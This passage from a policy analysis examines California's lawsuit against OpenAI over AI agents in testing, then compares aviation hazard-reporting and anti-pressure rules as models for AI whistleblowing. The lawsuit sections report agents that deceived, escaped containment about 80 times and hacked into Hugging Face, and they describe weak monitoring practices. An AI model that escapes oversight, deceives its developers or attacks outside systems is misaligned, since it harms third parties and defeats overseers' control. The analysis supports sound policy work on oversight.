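One explanation is that the act defines a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it hurts someone, and this one isn't known to have done so. If the state relied on the agents' deception instead, it would have to show an increased catastrophic risk. A breach of OpenAI's published safety framework would be a better basis for a claim, but the state alleges breaches of "internal policies", which may be separate documents that SB 53 doesn't require the company to follow.

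The older laws are also more useful to the state. SB 53 excuses some misleading statements made in good faith, but an honest mistake can still violate the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public. The state also wants a court order that changes how OpenAI works, which the older laws clearly allow, whereas SB 53's transparency chapter relies on fines.

The omission suggests that SB 53, the first state law written for frontier developers, was not the easiest law to use in the state's first big case about testing frontier models. It doesn't show that OpenAI complied with SB 53, and Bonta's office may add a claim under that law once it has seen more documents.

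The lawsuit could help an employee who wants to report an incentive problem. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protects reports of suspected breaches of any state statute, including the Unfair Competition Law. If testing dangerous models hastily can be an unfair business practice, the engineer can cite that law even though her employer's framework promises only "testing". She would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken it. An Attorney General's lawsuit based on a similar argument would help her show this, at least until a judge rejected the argument. Her case would still differ from California's, because her company's cut in testing has not yet led to an attack on anyone.

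### What the state wants

The state asks for an injunction against the alleged unfair practices and an order that OpenAI "abate" the nuisance, which means fixing whatever causes it. It also wants OpenAI to repay money gained through unfair competition, give up profits, and pay the state's legal fees.

The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group. If a judge treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, less than one engineer's annual pay at a leading developer. If the judge instead counted a violation for each person who received a misleading statement, and 100,000 Californians had received one, the total would be $500 million. So the state has both a financial and a legal reason to emphasise what OpenAI told the public.

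The proposed orders matter more for safety, but they are vague. Vinyas calls them "somewhat underspecified" compared with the requests in other states' lawsuits, which range from mandatory incident disclosure to a halt on new models until third parties verify the guardrails. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Myrow, thinks a judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring and add other safeguards. Someone would have to define adequate monitoring before a judge could enforce such an order.

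Better monitoring would reduce the danger without changing the priorities that Bonta blames for it. An order could also address those priorities, for example by forbidding managers with a launch target from approving high-risk tests, or by requiring the company to give a written reason whenever it shortens one. Nothing published suggests that the state has asked for such terms. The state could justify them more easily if it first proved that a target or deadline had affected the tests that led to the attack.

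Any order may also come late. A reader replying to Vinyas doubted that the case would move fast enough to have any effect unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial. Neither such a request nor a formal answer from OpenAI appears to have become public. In his newsletter of 22 November, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had put "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, but he announced no further filing.

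### OpenAI's defence

Pusateri told NPR that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major developer has found. He said that since the attack, OpenAI had worked extensively and transparently to understand and address the problem. He pointed to its detailed technical report, the independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals.

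Being singled out is rarely a legal defence, just as a speeding driver can't escape a fine by pointing at other speeding cars. It is a better answer to the claim about culture, because Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. If developers with different cultures had the same failures, the cause may lie in the technology, or in a race they all share, rather than in anything particular to OpenAI. METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). On that evidence, weak containment is common. It can still be unreasonable, but it would be odd to blame it on one company's culture.

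Testing Bonta's explanation would require comparing developers. OpenAI's priorities would be a plausible cause if its agents escaped far more often per thousand tests than its rivals' did, or if it alone had overruled staff who asked for better monitoring. The raw count of 80 is not enough to show this, because a company that runs more tests, or looks harder for failures, will find more of them.

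The state has some evidence specific to OpenAI. NPR reports that after the attack the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The New York Times describes emails in which executives answered a warning about monitoring by insisting on speed, which would show why the company had not done this monitoring.

OpenAI's point about transparency also has some merit. Much of what Bonta alleges comes from reports that the company published voluntarily, and its rivals may conclude that publishing less is safer. A judge who wanted to avoid that could treat prompt disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty. Disclosure would not excuse OpenAI from answering a subpoena, though, because a company that chooses what to publish can leave out whatever is most embarrassing.

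### What insiders contributed

The complaint includes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees that rapid progress in AI could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Bonta uses this prediction about the technology to show that the concern is urgent. It doesn't describe a meeting, schedule or decision at OpenAI, and he doesn't use it to prove what happened in July.

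No published account shows that a confidential report started or shaped the case. The known sources of information are Hugging Face's discovery of the attack, OpenAI's disclosures, the work of outside researchers and what OpenAI told the Attorney General's office. SB 53 exempts confidential reports from public records requests, so one could exist without anyone outside the office knowing. But the public material was already enough to begin an investigation without one.

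NPR reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. This accusation is not a separate retaliation claim, and winning the case would not give any dismissed researcher a job back. But it may lead the state to ask for records about how OpenAI treated people who complained.

Bonta's office clearly thinks that insiders could add something. When it announced the lawsuit, it asked "anyone with information relevant to this case" to get in touch, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). By the state's account, the company had handed over communications with outsiders, and these would rarely explain why managers had made a decision. An employee might be able to supply:

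- the plan for the July tests, with any monitoring that managers had postponed or cut
- warnings from staff and the replies they received
- the internal policy that OpenAI allegedly broke, and any exception that someone approved
- bonus terms or launch targets for the people who approved the tests
- the company's own list of the 80 losses of control, with its assessment of each

The last item could help OpenAI as much as the state, if most of the 80 turned out to be trivial.

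An employee could help investigators without handing over any documents. Investigators have to describe the documents they want, and a company can read a broad request narrowly. If an employee tells them when a risk review took place and who attended, they can request the minutes of that specific meeting. The company would then find it much harder to respond with only public material, such as a blog post.

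Now that the state has sued, it can also use discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Ho expects this to produce a fuller account of what happened. Discovery reduces the need for an insider to copy files, which is the riskiest part of reporting. But Myrow warns that a settlement before trial could keep much of the evidence private. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records on the attack, so deleting them now would be dangerous for the company.

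### One company or the whole industry

An injunction would bind only OpenAI, so the prisoner's dilemma between developers would remain. However, a light requirement, such as better monitoring, would give rivals less of an advantage than one that delayed every launch by a month.

Myrow suggests an order could send a signal to rivals, and there is good reason to expect them to notice. Several are based in California, Bonta's office says it is monitoring the industry, and the legal theory it is using against OpenAI would work against any developer that made similar promises and had similar escapes. A company might improve its monitoring to avoid being sued next. It might instead make vaguer promises, which would protect it from the fraud claim without making anybody safer. A trial judge's ruling would not bind other courts, so the legal threat to rivals would become much stronger if an appeals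 court upheld it.

Four days before Bonta sued, advocacy groups including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in the same court. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that none of the developers has a realistic plan to prevent harm from its systems. They want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). An order against all five would remove the objection that one can't slow down while the other four continue, though companies in other countries could carry on.

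The groups will probably find it harder to win than the state will. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, but the Attorney General doesn't have to meet that condition. The groups are also asking a judge to stop an industry, while Bonta is asking for an order that would make a single company test its products more safely. Bonta could sue the other developers one at a time, but he would need evidence about each, and so far OpenAI's testing is the best documented.

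## How aviation handles reports of hazards and production pressure

California sued OpenAI after an attack had happened. American aviation has a system that collects warnings from across the industry before accidents happen, and a law against pressuring the people who decide whether an aircraft is safe. The system and the law deal with problems much like the engineer's, and both have a mixed record.

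### The warning before TWA 514

On 1 December 1974, the crew of Trans World Airlines Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early on the way to Dulles airport, near Washington. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), the pilots reported through United's new anonymous programme that the charted approach was ambiguous. United warned its other pilots, but there was no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

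The warning also reached the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Linda Connell, who later ran the national reporting system, says the FAA replied that it didn't know what to do with the information. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association tells the story in *Secret is safe*. The company's internal channel had worked, but nobody at the FAA had the job of assessing the external report and passing it on. Bullock and Arnold feared the same outcome for AI disclosures when they urged California to set up a dedicated office.

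### Why pilots report to NASA

The FAA first tried to collect reports itself, but the programme it started in 1975 had received none after six months, according to AOPA. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a NASA paper, explains that people hesitate to describe their own errors to "an authority which has the power to discipline or economically penalize the reporter". The pilots' union told the FAA that it could not receive the reports itself and suggested NASA, which knew aviation but couldn't punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, run by NASA and funded by the FAA.

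Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else with an interest can send NASA a report, however minor the matter seems. They don't have to allege a breach of law or predict a certain number of deaths. An analyst removes whatever could identify the reporter but keeps the useful details, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In the published version, for example, the airport may appear as "ZZZ". By 1996 NASA had processed more than 338,000 reports and said it had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

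Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using a report to NASA in an enforcement case, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a pilot's mistake another way, it can still record a violation, but it generally waives the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot reported it promptly. Flying's *ASRS* presents this immunity as a way to encourage reports.

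The immunity covers only penalties from the FAA. It doesn't stop an airline from firing a pilot who embarrasses it. For protection against being fired, pilots rely on confidentiality and on a separate whistleblower law, whose procedures Senator Grassley's AI bill would use.

### From reports to alerts

The Aviation Safety Reporting System now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In an older account, the news organisation InvestigateWest reported that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days, on a budget that had not grown since 1997.

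When the reports suggest a hazard, ASRS sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to correct it. In February 2026 it issued 36 alerts and received 8,846 reports, or about one alert for every 250. Most alerts concerned airports and air traffic control. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. It also publishes a newsletter and a searchable database, so pilots can learn about a hazard even if the responsible organisation does nothing.

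An airline that hears about one crew chatting during a landing may blame the crew, but reports from many airlines can show that distraction is a common hazard. In 1981 the FAA introduced the industry-wide "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential tasks and conversation during take-off, landing and other critical stages of flight. NASA says its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) contributed considerably to the rule, but does not trace the rule to particular reports. Accident investigators had also blamed distraction, so ASRS was probably not the only influence.

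ASRS data has also supported the FAA's work on fatigue. Fatigue is closer to an incentive problem, because how tired pilots are depends partly on the schedules airlines set.

### Reports that did not prevent a collision

In January 2025 an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The jet was approaching runway 33, and Good Morning America found at least four earlier ASRS reports of safety incidents involving that runway. The Virginian Review reports that federal investigators later concluded the FAA had not responded properly to data on more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and commercial aircraft around the airport in about three years.

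Fifty years after the TWA crash, the FAA again had a warning and failed to act on it. Better protection for people who report hazards would not have helped much, since people had reported and the data existed. According to InvestigateWest, critics had complained years earlier that the FAA paid too little attention to ASRS, although FAA officials said they would never have heard of 95% of the incidents without ASRS and a related airline system.

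The reports also can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to send them. Mechanics sent 260 of the February reports, about 3%, but that share doesn't measure how much of the danger comes from maintenance. If a similar system for AI received more reports of shortened tests, developers might be shortening more tests, or testers might have become more willing to report them.

### Pressure on Boeing's safety staff

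The FAA lets some Boeing employees do safety work on its behalf, such as approving designs, inspecting aircraft and issuing airworthiness certificates. The arrangement is called an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and the employees are called unit members. Like the engineer, they judge a product that their employer wants to sell, but they can also withhold an approval that the aircraft legally needs, which she cannot do.

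In November 2016, at the height of work to certify the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its employees who also worked for the FAA. A whistleblower later gave Congress the results, which appear in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft. Of those who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of working for both organizations.

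Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, preferred to cite another result from the survey, that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. Boeing had explained its reporting process well, but many of the people who understood it still felt pressure. The survey recorded what staff perceived, so it doesn't show how often they approved something they shouldn't have.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 MAX, made a complaint much like the engineer's. In June and July 2018 he warned Boeing's leaders that the pace of production was endangering safety and recommended a temporary halt. Boeing did not slow down. One 737 MAX crashed that October and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Pierson, by then retired, had written to the board less than three weeks before the second crash and received no answer.

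Pierson and his lawyers then sent three letters to the FAA. The agency took five months to arrange an interview, and did so only after members of Congress had publicly pressed its head. Muilenburg testified that Boeing had looked into Pierson's concerns, added quality checks and reported back to him, but Pierson says the company never reported back.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the factory problems Pierson described contributed to either crash. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. A Boeing engineer had asked in December 2015 whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and the company's experts decided that pilots could cope. Unlike the engineer, who had identified a hazard, Pierson had warned about conditions that made hazards likely. His warning deserved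 an investigation even though it didn't predict these crashes. A regulator that judged such warnings by whether they matched the next accident would dismiss most of them.

### The 2020 law

Congress responded in December 2020 with section 44742 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49*. It forbids supervisors at a manufacturer of large aircraft to interfere with unit members' work for the FAA, and the FAA can fine the supervisor personally. Interference has two forms:

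- harassment, threats or similar behaviour that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence the unit member improperly
- other duties that conflict with the unit member's work for the FAA

The part about conflicting duties is more relevant to incentive problems, because duties can conflict even when no manager mistreats anyone. The law doesn't mention bonuses or deadlines.

Unit members must report interference to a designated office inside the company, which must investigate and send the case to the FAA with its findings. The FAA therefore learns of each report, but first through the company's account of it.

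Pressure continued after the law passed. The Insurance Journal (2020) reported that, before the law, the FAA had alleged that Boeing managers harassed workers and threatened to replace them to make them inspect faster, and refused a promotion interview to a manager who had reported undue pressure. According to the FAA (2021), Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two such cases and $5.4 million for missing targets under an earlier agreement.

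In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed another $3.1 million in fines for violations in late 2023 and early 2024. It said an employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the unit member had found that the aircraft didn't meet the standards. The FAA did not say whether the employee was a supervisor, in which case it could have fined them under the 2020 law. The proposed fines, which also covered hundreds of quality violations, total far less than the price of one aircraft.

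### What the expert panel found

Congress also ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture by an outside panel. The panel held more than 250 interviews and published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. By then Boeing had separated its unit members from the business units and given them an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser for concerns about their work. The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but it still saw room for retaliation through salaries and furlough rankings, which decide who goes on temporary unpaid leave. Some unit members said their managers' behaviour or their own assignments had changed.

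Employees also distrusted the anonymity of Boeing's reporting system, Speak Up, and preferred to tell their managers. Managers with power over pay and promotion could investigate reports from their own part of the company. Boeing didn't consistently tell people the outcome of their reports. SB 53's monthly updates would address this last problem at large AI developers.

The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) that it was tracking each one. It agreed readily after a very public failure had supported the panel's case.

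### Bonuses and the production cap

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month.

The limit reduced the reward for hurrying, because Boeing could not deliver more than 38 new aircraft a month however fast it worked. Boeing had to satisfy FAA inspectors to raise the limit. They allowed 42 a month in October 2025 and supported an increase to 47 in May 2026, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. But Fortune (2025) notes that production fell well below the limit in 2024, so the limit can't explain all of the slowdown. The FAA imposed the limit only after an accident, although Pierson had warned about the pace of production more than five years earlier.

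Boeing also changed its bonuses after the two crashes. The board began consulting its safety committee about executives' pay, and in 2020 it gave itself the right to reclaim bonuses from executives responsible for serious safety violations. But the FAA panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of the annual award for 2022.

In March 2024 Boeing said it would give safety and quality more weight. It is hard to tell whether this changed decisions in the factory, because the FAA was restricting production and inspecting the assembly lines at the same time.

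### The testing example in both systems

If AI had its own version of ASRS, the engineer could report that her employer had cut six weeks of tests to six days. She would not first have to decide whether the cut was illegal or catastrophic. If the analysts worked as fast as ASRS analysts once did, they would read her report within three days, before the launch.

If the analysts alerted her employer immediately, they might save the tests, but they would probably reveal who had reported. If testers at two other developers had sent similar reports, the analysts could warn the whole industry that developers were cutting biological tests to meet launch dates, without naming a company.

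Boeing's arrangement would help her differently. If the law required a unit member's approval before a launch, and she had that role, she could withhold approval after six days. Her manager's reply that the date is fixed probably wouldn't count as interference, because it contains no threat. A warning that she would lose her bonus unless she signed would come much closer to interference. If her employer had also made her responsible for releasing the model on time, she could argue that her duties conflicted.

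She would have to report the interference to an office at her own company, and the FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that she might still be penalized for it at her next pay review. But the company could not lawfully launch the model while she and any colleagues with the same authority refused to approve it. None of the American laws or bills on AI whistleblowing would give her that power.

### Where AI differs from aviation

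Anonymity is much easier to provide in aviation than in AI development. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 reports in February 2026, so changing the airport's name to "ZZZ" hides a pilot among thousands. Only a few companies train frontier models, and only a dozen people know both of the engineer's schedules. Analysts could hold her report until others arrived or until months after the launch, but by then it would be too late to restore the tests.

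The FAA's immunity is valuable to pilots because the FAA can take away their licences. AI engineers don't have licences, and this engineer hasn't broken any rule. She is afraid of her employer, so a regulator's promise not to punish her wouldn't help her. Developers can be fined under SB 53, so a similar promise might matter to them. A state could encourage them to report their own shortened tests by agreeing not to use those reports as evidence against them.

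Regulators also have less power over AI models than over aircraft. The FAA can ground an aircraft or limit its production, but no American agency has a comparable general power to license AI models. The EU's AI Office comes closer to having such power, though mainly once a model is on sale.

United gave away no commercial advantage when it warned people about a confusing approach to Dulles, but a report about an AI model might reveal its design, abilities or launch date. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers shows how seriously a developer can treat contact with outsiders. An independent body could receive the details in confidence and publish only a description of the hazard. It would need strong security and a law that prevents companies from using confidentiality agreements to block reports.

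An alert about a misleading chart gives airlines no reason to use it, but an alert that several AI developers are cutting tests might lead their competitors to do the same. Such an alert would therefore need to go to someone who could set a minimum level of testing for all developers.

No such minimum exists yet for AI testing. When a Boeing employee pressed for approval of the 737 MAX, the unit member could point to standards that the aircraft failed to meet. Nobody has agreed how many days of biological testing a frontier model needs, so analysts could count shortened tests but could not easily say which cuts were reckless. But pooled reports could help to create a standard. If testers recorded which tests their companies skipped, and what the released models turned out to be able to do, regulators would learn which tests they most needed to require.

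### Proposals to copy the model

NASA already runs a confidential reporting system for railways, and healthcare, firefighting and cybersecurity have developed their own systems. For AI, the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national reporting hub, modelled partly on the FAA's systems. The hub would probably be housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops technical standards. Like NASA, the institute has relevant expertise and doesn't punish the companies it would receive reports about.

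Congress has considered several schemes for reporting AI incidents. In July 2026, the House passed a defence bill that would create a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with whistleblower protections, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would instead require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

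Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill closest to the aviation model on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. His Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents "modeled after the aviation industry" (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). It would also require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment (Axios, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026).

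The compulsory testing could help the engineer more than the reporting system would, if the government's tests covered biological risks and didn't have to finish by her employer's launch date. The reporting system would help her only if it accepted reports from individual employees and treated a shortened test as reportable. The bill's stated purpose, quoted in AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), covers "risks" as well as incidents, which is encouraging. AIP's page lists no co-sponsors and no action since the bill was introduced. Like Grassley's bill, this one will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it.

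Developers could copy a smaller aviation scheme without waiting for Congress. In Washington state, Boeing, a machinists' union and the FAA have signed an agreement on safety reporting. The expert panel wanted similar programmes at every Boeing site because confidential, non-punitive reporting had worked well at other companies. An AI developer could sign such an agreement with its staff and a willing agency, and specify that staff may use it to report cuts to planned safety tests.
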